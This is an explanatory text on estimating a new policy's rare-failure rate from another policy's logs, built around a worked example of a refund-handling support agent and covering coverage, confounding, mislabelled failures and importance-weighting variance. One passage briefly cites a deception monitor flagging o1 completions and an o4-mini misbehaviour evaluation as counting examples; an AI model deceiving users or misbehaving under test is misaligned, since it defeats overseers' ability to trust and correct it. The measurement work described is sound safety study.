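# Estimating a new policy's rare-failure rate from another policy's logs

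## Policies, logs and the failure rate to be estimated

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a decision rule would perform, using records made while a different rule was in use. Its methods come from statistics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with systems that choose actions and observe the results. Researchers apply them in medicine, digital advertising and recommendation systems, where testing a poor rule on real people costs money or does harm.

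Most off-policy evaluation estimates an average, such as the share of listeners who play a recommended song. Sometimes the goal is to estimate how often a policy will cause a particular kind of failure, such as a crash, a fatal dose or a payment to a fraudster. This failure rate is also an average, the mean of a variable that equals 1 when the failure happens and 0 when it does not, so in principle every off-policy method applies to it. In practice, if the failure occurs once in a thousand cases, or once in a million, the logs contain very few examples of it and perhaps none.

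### States, actions and trajectories

A *state* is all the information the decision-maker has when choosing, such as a patient's chart, a car's sensor readings, or the text of a conversation so far. An *action* is one of the choices available in that state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every state, written π(a | s) for action a in state s. If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, that action has probability 1.

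A *trajectory* is one complete interaction. In *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014), it begins with a state drawn from a fixed starting distribution. The policy draws an action, the environment returns an outcome and a next state, and this repeats for a set number of steps, called the *horizon*. When the horizon is one step, the problem is called a contextual bandit. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the example of a doctor who picks a single treatment based on the patient's present condition. Over a longer horizon, each treatment also affects the patient's condition when the doctor picks the next one.

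The *logging policy* chose the actions recorded in the logs. The *target policy* is the new policy whose performance we want to estimate. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) note in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that other authors call the logging policy the "behavior policy" and the target policy the "evaluation policy". The *propensity* is the logging policy's probability of choosing the logged action in the logged state. Throughout, the two policies differ only in their choice of actions. The environment stays the same, meaning that the mix of incoming cases and the consequences of a given action in a given state do not change.

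A *failure* is some event, defined in advance, that either occurs in a trajectory or does not. The quantity wanted is

p = the probability that a trajectory under the target policy contains a failure.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) defines the failure rate the same way for driving scenarios, as the probability of entering a specified set of rare events under a given policy. The rate p is per trajectory, not per step, so it depends on the horizon. For example, an independent failure chance of 0.0001 at each of 50 steps gives a failure rate of about 0.005.

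### The refund example

Suppose an automated support agent handles customers' requests for a shop. One case in a hundred is a disputed claim, where what the customer says conflicts with the shop's records. The agent can refund the money immediately or do something slower, such as asking for evidence. An immediate refund on a disputed claim is a failure with probability 0.2, for example because the claim was fraudulent. The slower action never fails, and no action fails in an ordinary case.

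The logging policy refunds a disputed claim immediately with probability 0.05, and the target policy does so with probability 0.5. In ordinary cases the two act alike. A trajectory fails only if the claim is disputed, the agent refunds it at once and the refund turns out badly, so the failure rates are

logging policy: 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001

target policy: 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001

In 100,000 logged cases, the shop can expect about 1,000 disputed claims, including 50 immediate refunds, and 10 failures. It wants to learn from these cases that the new policy fails ten times as often as the old one. This one-step problem has only two kinds of state and is much simpler than anything a real shop would face, but the true answer follows from the set-up, so anyone can calculate a method's exact error.

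### Why use logs at all

The obvious way to learn p is to run the target policy and count its failures. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes running the policy and averaging the results as the simplest approach to policy evaluation. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why people who already run one policy often hesitate to try another. In their examples of website advertisements, medical treatments and personalised curricula for students, a bad policy can be costly or dangerous before anyone finds out that it is bad. A trial can also be slow, and Taufiq points out that it may be ethically problematic however much money is available, whereas logs already exist.

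Estimating p precisely by running the target policy means causing enough failures to count. Existing logs are useful because they can provide evidence about p without causing more failures. But if a shop has been cautious so far, its logs will contain few failures because its caution prevented them, and this makes the logs less informative about p.

### Bias, variance and relative error

Let p̂ stand for an estimate of p. Another month of logs would have given a different p̂, so the quality of an estimator depends on how it behaves over all the logs that the same process might have produced. *Bias* is the average of p̂ over those possible logs, minus p. *Variance* is the average squared distance of p̂ from its own average. The usual yardstick in off-policy evaluation is *mean squared error*, the average of (p̂ − p)², which works out as

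mean squared error = variance + bias²

Thomas and Brunskill draw from this sum the lesson that an unbiased estimate is often not the best one, since a little bias can buy a large cut in variance. What they ask for instead is *consistency*: the mean squared error should go to zero as the logs grow without limit. (Their formal version requires convergence with probability one, which is a slightly different condition.)

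Suppose the shop used the failure rate in its old logs as its forecast for the new policy. With more logs, the variance of that forecast shrinks towards zero, but the forecast converges to 0.0001, a tenth of the true rate. Its mean squared error converges to 0.0009², or 0.00000081. The forecast is inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to the true rate however many logs the shop collects.

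When p is small, mean squared error also has the defect that a crude estimate can have an error as small as 0.00000081. Estimating zero without looking at any data is cruder still, and its mean squared error is p², or 0.000001. A trial of the target policy on n cases has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/n, which falls to 0.000001 only when n reaches 999. Judged by squared error alone, a team with a budget of 500 trial cases should therefore skip the trial and estimate zero.

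The error in estimating a rare event's probability p must therefore be measured relative to p. In *Safe Start*, Lam and Meesena (2026) call an estimate p̂ good if it is within some fraction ε of the true probability, so that |p̂ − p| ≤ εp. By this criterion, zero is what they call a "lousy estimate", because its error is p and it therefore fails for every ε below 1. The corresponding measure of an estimator's precision is its *relative error*, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true failure rate.

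Relative error is based on the standard deviation, which does not reflect bias, so it is a fair measure only for estimators with little or no bias. For example, an estimator that always guesses zero has a relative error of zero. For estimators with more bias, a better measure is the root mean squared error divided by p, which is 100 per cent for the constant guess of zero and 90 per cent for the old logs' raw failure rate.

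Relative error also treats underestimates and overestimates differently. An estimate ten times too low is off by 90 per cent, while one ten times too high is off by 900 per cent, even though the low estimate may be more dangerous. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) says that underestimates can miss real failure modes, and that overestimates create false alarms or send auditors to the wrong place. Measuring error on a logarithmic scale would treat the two equally, but the logarithm of zero is undefined, and estimates of rare failure rates are often zero.

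### What direct deployment would cost

Any estimate from logs needs something to stand comparison with, and the natural benchmark is the trial that the logs are meant to replace. Suppose the shop runs the target policy on n independent cases and reports the fraction that fail. A single case contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p, and since 1² = 1 the mean of its square is p as well, which makes its variance p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent cases divides the variance by n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives

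relative error = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

where the last step uses the fact that 1 − p is close to 1. The product np is the expected number of failures. A trial of a thousand cases and a trial of a million are thus equally precise, in relative terms, if each can expect the same number of failures.

A relative error of 10 per cent requires np = 100, and with p = 0.001 that means 100,000 trajectories. Halving the error multiplies the requirement by four, and a failure ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. For the refund agent's target policy the formula gives these figures:

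| Trajectories under the target policy | Expected failures | Relative error | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 316% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10% | practically nil |

Even in the last row, a relative error of 10 per cent means that the estimate falls within 10 per cent of the true failure rate only about two times in three. Raising that to 95 times in 100 takes about 384,000 trajectories, if the count of failures roughly follows a bell curve. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, start from a more cautious calculation based on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance of a large error using only the variance. For the same accuracy, this calculation gives almost two million trajectories.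 That number is sufficient but not necessary, and it is larger because the inequality assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of language models. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied a model they had fine-tuned to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand completions from either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contained no failures, and two counts of zero could not show whether the fine-tuning had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand completions to find out.

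Developers' own reports also contain examples of direct counting. OpenAI's documentation for its o1 model describes a deception monitor that flagged 0.17 per cent of completions from 100,000 synthetic prompts. If there was one completion per prompt, that is about 170 flags and a relative error of roughly 8 per cent, which is quite good, at least for measuring how often the monitor raises a flag. Another evaluation, of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, found no instance of the misbehaviour under test in 2,800 runs. A true rate of one in 10,000 would produce that result about three times in four, and a rate of one in a million would produce it nearly always. The result therefore supports an upper bound on the rate but can't be used to distinguish between these two rates.

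The shop's trial of 100,000 cases would take time and cause about 100 failures, some 90 more than the old policy would have caused over the same period. Estimating the failure rate from logs avoids those 90 extra failures, but the estimate will probably be less precise, because 100,000 logged cases include only 50 examples of the action that matters. Douglas and colleagues show that a logging policy designed for the purpose can yield a more accurate estimate than running the target policy itself, but the refund logs did not come from such a policy.

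Two families of methods estimate p from such logs. Importance weighting keeps the logged trajectories unchanged and weights each one by the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the logging policy. Nearest-neighbour resampling builds artificial trajectories for the target policy by joining logged transitions that start close to the required state and action. The direct method, a relative of resampling that *PERRY* (2025) lists among the standard approaches, fits a model of outcomes to the logs and uses it to estimate the target policy's performance. Doubly robust estimators combine such a model with importance weights.

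## What the logs must contain for the question to have an answer

A shop could have unlimited logs and still be unable to work out p. Statisticians say that data *identify* a quantity if an infinite supply of the same kind of data would be consistent with only one value of it. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) settles whether the data identify the quantity of interest before turning to estimation from a finite sample.

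Logs identify p if four conditions hold. The logging policy must sometimes have done whatever the target policy may do. The logs must include every factor that influenced both the choice of action and the chance of failure. The environment must not have changed, and the failure labels must be correct. If any condition fails, the estimate can stay biased however long the logs become.

### Coverage

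*Coverage* means that the logging policy had a positive probability of taking any action the target policy might take in the same state or, where actions are continuous, an action arbitrarily close to it. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls this "full support". The refund logs have coverage because the old agent immediately refunded 5 per cent of disputed claims.

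Suppose instead that the old agent followed a strict rule and never refunded a disputed claim immediately. Now imagine two worlds that differ only in how often such a refund turns out badly. In one, the probability is 0.2, as before, and the target policy's failure rate is 0.001. In the other, both are zero. Because the old agent never made these refunds, its logs would look the same in both worlds and contain no failures. Any calculation based only on the logs would therefore give the same answer in both worlds, and that answer would be wrong in at least one of them.

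Importance weighting still produces an estimate here, but the estimate depends on an arbitrary choice of whether 1 stands for a failure or a success. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the method implicitly assigns an outcome of zero to every action outside coverage. If 1 stands for a failure, the missing refunds all count as safe, and the estimate of p is 0. If 1 stands for a success and the analyst subtracts the estimated success rate from 1, the missing refunds all count as failures, and the estimate is 0.005. In one experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0. This shift doesn't change the true ranking of the policies, but plain weighting then selected much worse ones.

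Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that a trajectory's weight is a product of one ratio per step, so the whole product is undefined if the logging policy's probability is zero at any step. If the target policy has a 0.1 per cent chance at each step of taking an action to which the logging policy gives zero probability, about 4.9 per cent of its 50-step trajectories will contain at least one such action.

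Chen and colleagues distinguish missing coverage from thin coverage, where the logging policy took the action but very rarely. Under thin coverage, infinite logs would identify p, but real logs may not contain the action at all. If the old agent immediately refunded one in 100,000 disputed claims, then a log of 100,000 cases, 1,000 of them disputed claims, would have only about a 1% chance of containing such a refund. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) therefore treats absent actions and actions too scarce to learn from in the same way, which seems sensible when failures are rare.

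The mean weight provides a simple check for missing coverage. Sachdeva and colleagues show that its expected value and the target policy's probability of taking an uncovered action add up to 1. Under the strict rule, every ordinary case has a weight of 1 and every disputed claim has a weight of 0.5, because the target policy takes the slower action half as often as the old agent did. The expected mean weight is therefore 0.995, and the missing 0.005 is the target policy's probability of receiving a disputed claim and refunding it immediately. With 100,000 cases, the mean varies by only about 0.00016 between sets of logs, so the gap is easy to see. However, logs with very thin coverage usually produce the same gap, so the check can't reliably distinguish actions the old agent never took from actions it took very rarely.

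### What can be bounded without coverage

Even without coverage, the logs put limits on p. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, divide a policy's performance into a part that the data identify and a part that they do not. For a failure rate this gives

p = p_in + q × f

where p_in is the probability that the target policy stays within coverage and the trajectory fails, q is the probability that it leaves coverage, and f is the failure probability among the trajectories that leave. The logs identify p_in and q but contain no information about f. Since f is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, and therefore

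p_in ≤ p ≤ p_in + q

We cannot justify a narrower interval from the logs alone, because both extremes of f are consistent with them. Khan and colleagues describe such intervals as analogues of the bounds Charles Manski introduced in 1990. Collecting more logs reduces the sampling error in p_in and q, but the interval never becomes narrower than q.

With the strict rule, p_in is 0 and q is 0.005, so p lies between 0 and 0.005. The upper limit is five times the true rate of 0.001. This is a favourable case, because the only new thing the target policy does is the dangerous one. If it also offered store credit to a tenth of ordinary customers, a harmless action the old agent never took, q would rise to 0.104 and the upper limit would be about a hundred times the true rate.

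When there are no failures within coverage, the upper limit divided by p is 1/f. The interval is therefore very wide relative to p whenever most of the target policy's new behaviour is harmless, as a shop would hope of any policy it is seriously considering. For the interval to be no wider than p, q can't exceed p, so the refund agent could depart from the logs in at most one case in a thousand.

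Estimating an average reward requires much less coverage than estimating a rare-failure rate. If q, the uncovered share of cases, is 0.104 and satisfied customers within coverage make up 60 per cent of all cases, the overall satisfaction rate is between 60 and about 70 per cent, which may be precise enough for a decision. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) combines a point estimate for the covered group with a worst case for everyone else. The result is informative when the uncovered group is small relative to the effect in the covered group, which is seldom true for rare failures.

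A narrower interval requires an assumption about f. Khan and colleagues assume that an action's expected outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states. In the shop's logs, immediate refunds of ordinary claims never fail. If a disputed claim is at distance d from the nearest ordinary one, an immediate refund on it therefore fails with probability at most L × d. If L × d is below 1, this lowers the upper limit on p to 0.005 × L × d. The new limit is correct only if L × d is at least 0.2, and we can't confirm that from the logs. Khan and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several values of L to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

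Sachdeva and colleagues consider three other responses to uncovered actions: forbidding them, accepting only policies that rarely take them, and predicting their outcomes with a model. The first two change which policy is under consideration. Prediction keeps the original policy, but the model has to be right where there are no data to check it. In their experiments, the methods that relied on such a model became substantially worse as the researchers removed input features from it.

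Logs can sometimes identify the difference between two policies' failure rates without identifying either rate. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026), a working paper about software agents that call tools, shows that uncovered actions cancel if both policies take them with the same probability in each state. Suppose the shop has two candidate agents that both refund half of all disputed claims immediately and differ only in actions that the old agent also took. The immediate refunds, which the old agent never made, add the same unknown amount to both failure rates, so the logs still identify the difference. If the two policies take uncovered actions with different probabilities, the logs give only an interval for the difference. Its width is the sum of the absolute differences between the policies' probabilities of those actions, averaged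 over states.

Li tested this in five runs on public tool-calling tasks, after removing some actions from the logging policy. The logs were not enough to identify either policy's own performance in any run. They were enough to identify the difference in performance between the two policies in all five runs, once the new policy copied the baseline wherever their disagreement involved an uncovered action. The intervals were still too wide to certify an improvement in any run.

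### Logging policies without randomness

Many real systems always choose the same action in the same state, so their logs lack coverage for any target policy that ever chooses differently. Narita and colleagues suggest a workaround for systems that choose by applying a threshold to continuous measurements.

Suppose the old agent gives each claim a fraud score and refunds it immediately if the score is below 0.3. Claims scoring 0.299 and 0.301 are nearly identical, but the agent refunds only the first immediately. Comparing many such pairs gives the effect of an immediate refund at the threshold. Narita and colleagues formalise this by averaging the logging policy's action probabilities over a small ball around each state and letting the ball shrink. At the threshold, both actions have a positive average probability even though the policy never randomises. They assume that each action's average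 outcome does not jump at the threshold, and this assumption replaces coverage.

That assumption gives the effect only at the threshold. To evaluate any target policy, they add a second assumption, that the difference in average outcome between two actions is the same in every state. This is a strong assumption for failure probabilities. Suppose the new agent refunds immediately up to a score of 0.6, and 30 per cent of claims are spread evenly between the two thresholds. Suppose also that the failure probability of an immediate refund rises linearly from 0.001 at the old threshold to 0.01 at the new one, while the slower action never fails. The change adds 0.3 × 0.0055 = 0.00165 to the failure rate. The method would predict an increase of 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

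Narita and colleagues acknowledge that without the second assumption, their method measures only the effect at the threshold, which may be enough for a small change in the threshold. The method also discards most of the logs. When they applied it to coupons at the online marketplace Mercari, between 2,758 and 9,602 of 89,486 customers were close enough to the threshold to use, depending on the width of the band around it. A one-in-a-thousand failure would occur about three times in the smallest of those samples.

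Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, consider logs that cover more than the target policy needs, although the title may suggest a remedy for missing coverage. They drop the irrelevant records, apply importance weighting to the rest, and rescale by the probability that a logged record is relevant, which the analyst must know. This can greatly reduce the variance, but it provides no information about actions missing from the logs.

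Their analysis refines the coverage condition so that the logs need to cover only those of the target policy's actions that can have a nonzero outcome, which here means a failure. If the shop knows that asking for evidence can never cause a failure, it doesn't need logged examples of asking, but it has to know this from a source other than the logs.

### Causes that the logs omit

A comparison of logged actions can mislead even when coverage is perfect, because the logging policy may have chosen actions using features that are related to the outcome. In the Mercari data, customers selected for a coupon spent less than the others, by 17 per cent of the average purchase value. The policy had tended to pick customers who were unlikely to buy anything. After correcting for this, Narita and colleagues estimated that selection increased spending by 35 to 92 per cent of the average. They could make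 the correction because the company had recorded the features that the policy used.

If the logs omit such a feature, the problem is *hidden confounding*, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose staff rather than software handled the shop's old claims. Half of the disputed claims come from regular customers, whom the staff recognise, and half from strangers. An immediate refund fails with probability 0.02 for a regular and 0.38 for a stranger, so the average is 0.2, as before. The staff immediately refund 9 per cent of the regulars' disputed claims and 1 per cent of the strangers'. The logs record only that a claim was disputed, so they show an overall propensity of 5 per cent, as before.

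Nine in ten of the logged immediate refunds on disputed claims went to regulars, so the failure rate among those refunds is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.056. The new agent can't recognise customers and refunds half of each group, so the failure rate among its refunds is 0.2 and its true overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001. Importance weighting with the logged information converges to 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.056 = 0.00028, which is 28 per cent of the true rate. No test on the logs alone can reveal the problem, because a shop where all disputed claims are alike and 5.6 per cent of immediate refunds on them fail would produce exactly the same logs.

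Caution makes this problem worse for rare failures. If experienced staff take a risky action only when they can tell it is safe from information missing from the logs, their records make the action look safe in general. This does not happen if a program chose every action using only information in the logs and a random draw independent of everything else. Li's experiments meet this condition, and their logs contain the complete decision context and the exact probability of every available action. Records of decisions by doctors or customer-service workers rarely come close to this.

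### Environments that change

Logs describe the environment in which the logging policy operated. Suppose that after the logs end, a new kind of fraud spreads and immediate refunds on disputed claims start to fail with probability 0.4. The target policy's failure rate is now 0.002, but an estimate from the old logs is still 0.001. If disputed claims rise from 1 to 3 per cent of cases, the shop can detect the change by counting claims as they arrive and adjust its estimate, but it can't detect that refunds have become riskier without making some.

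The target policy may itself change the cases that arrive. Once fraudsters learn that the new agent refunds half of all disputed claims without asking for evidence, they'll probably submit more of them. The old agent's logs can't contain this reaction, even if nothing else changes before the new agent starts work.

Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, relax the assumption that the environment never changes. They assume that it stays fixed within periods, that the analyst knows when each period begins, and that there is a small amount of new data from the current one. Pooling data from recent periods can introduce so much bias that confidence intervals become invalid, so they use the old data to make a prediction and the new data to correct its errors.

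In Li's results for an altered environment, a model trained on the old data had a mean absolute error of 0.0948, while a doubly robust estimator, which also used new logs for the correction, had an error of 0.0227. For rare failures, the new data will often be too sparse to help. If the shop's original agent had handled 5,000 cases since the change, it would have made only two or three immediate refunds on disputed claims, and the correction would depend almost entirely on those.

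### Labels that are wrong

So far the logs have shown correctly which trajectories failed. In practice, a *detector*, which may be a program or a human reviewer, decides which ones to flag. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the probability that it flags a real failure. Its *false-positive rate*, r, is the probability that it flags a trajectory without a failure. Flags come from both groups, so the proportion of trajectories with a flag is

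m = s × p + r × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (m − r) / (s − r)

The correction works whenever s is greater than r and the analyst knows both. When the logs come from another policy, the analyst must first estimate m, the flag rate under the target policy, for example by importance weighting. s and r must also be the values for the target policy's trajectories.

Take a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. In a million trajectories, the expected counts are approximately:

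| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No failure | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

About 92 per cent of the flags are false, and the raw flag rate is almost eleven times the failure rate. The formula recovers the true failure rate, since (0.0010899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0001. But it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small mistake in r has a large effect. If the analyst believes r is 0.001 when it is really 0.0011, the formula gives 0.00021, more than twice the true rate. If r is really 0.0009, the same belief leads to a negative estimate.

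An error of 0.9 per cent in r changes the estimate of p by 10 per cent. Measuring r with a standard error that small would require about 12 million trajectories known to contain no failure. It is easier to have people check the 1,090 flags, find the 90 real failures, and divide by the sensitivity, s, to get an estimate of 100 failures. If the checkers are reliable, this method doesn't require r, but it still depends on s.

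A detector's sensitivity under one policy may not hold under another, because it is an average over different kinds of failure, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose the detector looks for doctored photographs. It flags 95 per cent of fraudulent refunds where the customer sent a doctored photograph and 10 per cent of those where the customer sent nothing. The old agent seldom refunded a disputed claim without seeing a photograph, so 94 per cent of its failures involved a doctored one, and the detector's measured sensitivity was 90 per cent. The new agent often refunds without a photograph. If only 20 per cent of its failures involve a doctored one, the sensitivity falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27. An analyst who still uses 0.9 will estimate less than a third of the true failure rate, even after removing every false positive.

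Reweighting the old logs can give refunds without photographs their proper share, but it cannot recover the failures among them that the detector missed, which are most of them. To measure the detector's sensitivity to these failures, the shop needs examples identified by other means, such as a full investigation of a random sample of refunds without photographs, or staged fraudulent claims in a test system.

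## Importance weighting for a single decision

The new refund agent immediately refunds disputed claims ten times as often as the old one, so importance weighting counts each such failure in the old logs as ten.

### The estimator

Let F equal 1 if a case fails and 0 if it does not. For a logged case with state s and action a, the importance weight is

w = π_target(a | s) / π_logging(a | s)

where the denominator is the propensity. From n logged cases, the estimate of the failure rate is the average of w times F:

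p̂ = (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ) / n

Cases that did not fail add nothing to the sum, so p̂ is the total weight of the logged failures divided by the number of cases.

This estimator is unbiased if the logs have coverage. Let P(s) be the probability that an incoming case has state s, and f(s, a) the probability that action a fails in that state. A logged case combines s with a with probability P(s) × π_logging(a | s), so the expected value of wF for one case is

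Σ P(s) × π_logging(a | s) × [π_target(a | s) / π_logging(a | s)] × f(s, a) = Σ P(s) × π_target(a | s) × f(s, a) = p

The sum is over every state-action pair that the logging policy can produce. The logging policy's probabilities cancel, and coverage ensures that the sum includes all of the target policy's failures. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017) give the same proof for average rewards in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*.

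Averaging n independent cases leaves the expected value at p and divides the variance by n. If a single case has finite variance, the mean squared error therefore goes to zero as the logs grow, so the estimator is consistent. With finitely many states and actions, coverage guarantees finite variance because it bounds the weights. If the weights are unbounded, the variance can be infinite, as Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo*. In that case, the estimate still converges to p with probability one, which requires only coverage (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*), but its mean squared error is infinite for logs of any size.

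### Precision depends on the weights of the failures

The variance of wF for a single case is the mean of its square minus p². Since F² = F, the mean of the square is the expected value of w²F in the logs. One of the two factors of w cancels the propensity, just as it did in the proof above, and turns an average over the logs into an average under the target policy:

E_logging[w²F] = E_target[wF] = p × E_target[w | F]

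The last factor is the average weight of the failures that the target policy would cause. Call it W. The variance for a single case is then pW − p², and dividing by n and by p² gives

relative variance of p̂ = (W/p − 1) / n

The relative error is the square root of this, approximately √(W/(np)). In a direct trial the target policy produces its own logs, so every weight is 1 and the formula gives √(1/(np)), as before. Therefore, n logged cases estimate p about as precisely as n/W cases from a direct trial. The weights of cases that did not fail do not appear in the formula.

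The number of logged failures limits the estimate's precision. If every failure has the same weight, W is the ratio of the two policies' failure rates, and the relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of logged failures. If the weights differ between failures, W is larger than that ratio and the estimate is less precise. Importance weighting with ten logged failures therefore gives at most the relative precision of a direct trial with ten failures.

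In the refund example, 100,000 logged cases contain about 10 failures, each with a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. The typical estimate is 10 × 10/100,000 = 0.001, which is correct. The relative variance is (10/0.001 − 1)/100,000, or about 0.1, so the relative error is about 32 per cent. A direct trial of the same size has a relative error of 10 per cent. The logs therefore give only as much precision as a direct trial of 10,000 cases.

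Suppose the shop is considering a more cautious agent, which immediately refunds a disputed claim with probability 0.005. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.00001. The same 10 logged failures now have a weight of 0.005/0.05 = 0.1 each, so the typical estimate is 10 × 0.1/100,000 = 0.00001. The relative error is again 32 per cent. A direct trial of 100,000 cases would produce only one failure on average. Its relative error would be 100 per cent, with a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures. The logs therefore give a more precise estimate than the trial, which would need a million cases to match them.

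This advantage is why engineers use importance weighting to simulate rare events. They sample from a distribution that produces more failures, then reweight the results to match the original distribution. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies this method to a robot's starting scenarios. The robot's baseline failure rate is about 0.00036, so observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 ordinary runs.

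In Owen's example, a software project has ten tasks with random durations, and the rare event is that it takes more than 70 days. He first made every task four times longer on average, and a single run out of 10,000 had 43 per cent of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs he estimated the probability at 0.000032, with a standard error of about 1 per cent of that figure. The variance was roughly 1,200 times lower than with ordinary simulation. An analyst with old logs cannot change the sampling in this way, because the logging policy has already determined which failures are in the logs and how much weight each one gets.

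### Effective sample size

Analysts often summarise the loss of precision from weighting by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the refund example, 99,000 ordinary cases have a weight of 1, 50 immediate refunds have a weight of 10, and 950 disputed claims that the old agent handled more slowly have a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The weights sum to 100,000 and their squares to about 104,000, so the effective sample size is about 96,000. The estimate rests on about 10 events, but an analyst could easily conclude from the effective sample size that weighting has lost only 4 per cent of the data.

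| Target policy's refund probability on disputed claims | Weight of each failure | Effective sample size | Direct trial cases the logs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 96,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 99,960 | 1,000,000 |

The effective sample size is about ten times too high for the bolder agent and ten times too low for the cautious one. This happens because Owen's derivation of the formula treats the weights as fixed and assumes that every outcome has the same variance whatever its weight. Owen points out that in practice the outcomes are linked to the weights. In the refund logs the link is extreme, because all the uncertainty is in the 50 immediate refunds and the other 99,950 cases cannot fail. Elvira (2018) lists the assumptions and approximations behind the formula and discusses how to develop measures without its limitations.

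A simple fix is to apply the formula to the failures alone, dividing the square of the sum of their weights by the sum of their squared weights. Both refund agents then have an effective number of 10 failures. The reciprocal of this number is almost exactly the relative variance that an analyst would estimate from the logs, so 10 corresponds to a relative standard error of 32 per cent. This measure still describes only the failures in the logs.

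### Why most estimates are too low

Even when an estimator is unbiased, most individual estimates can be on the same side of the truth. Suppose the shop has only 5,000 logged cases, with an expected 0.5 failures among them. About 61 per cent of such logs contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. A log with one failure gives 10/5,000 = 0.002, twice the true rate, and more failures give higher estimates. The estimates average 0.001, the true rate, but none can fall between 0 and 0.002.

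Doroudi and colleagues work out when this happens. The chance of seeing no failure in n cases is at least one half when the probability of a logged failure is at most about ln(2)/n, or at most about 0.69 expected failures in the log. For the refund agent, this holds for logs of up to roughly 6,900 cases. The asymmetry is mild at 100,000 cases, where about 46 per cent of estimates are too low, 42 per cent are too high and the rest are exactly right.

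Unequal weights can reintroduce the asymmetry even when the logs contain many failures. Suppose half of disputed claims come with a photograph. The old agent immediately refunded 10 per cent of those with a photograph and 0.05 per cent of those without. The new agent immediately refunds half of each kind, and an immediate refund fails with probability 0.2 in either case, so the true failure rate is still 0.001. A failure now has a weight of 5 if the claim came with a photograph and 1,000 if it didn't.

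In 100,000 cases, the shop can expect 10 failures with a photograph and 0.05 without. About 95 per cent of logs therefore contain no failures without a photograph, and they typically give an estimate of 10 × 5/100,000 = 0.0005, half the true rate. In the other 5 per cent, a single such failure adds 1,000/100,000 = 0.01, making the estimate about ten times too high. The average weight W is 502.5, so the estimate's true relative error is 224 per cent. But an analyst with a typical log would see ten failures of equal weight and calculate a relative error of 32 per cent.

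In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) analyse this problem for simulations with a poorly chosen sampling distribution. The sample may contain many failures of moderate weight but none from the region where failures are most likely and the weights are huge. The estimate is then much too low, but its sample variance looks normal. They show that when the sample is too small, the estimator converges to the probability of a smaller event within the failure event. In the shop's case, this smaller event is a failure with a photograph, which has probability 0.0005.

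The shop can detect this danger even if the log contains no failures, because it knows both policies. The new agent would immediately refund a disputed claim without a photograph in 0.25 per cent of cases. That action has a weight of 1,000, so a log of 100,000 cases contains an average of 0.25 such refunds. The shop should not trust the estimate, even if the calculated error is small, unless it has some other reason to believe that these refunds are safe.

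The problem is more serious when comparing policies. A second candidate might immediately refund 80 per cent of disputed claims with a photograph and none without. Its failure rate is 0.005 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0008, so it is safer than the first candidate. Yet in a typical log the same ten failures have a weight of 8 under the safer candidate and 5 under the riskier one, giving estimates of 0.0008 and 0.0005. The shop would choose the riskier candidate about 95 times in 100.

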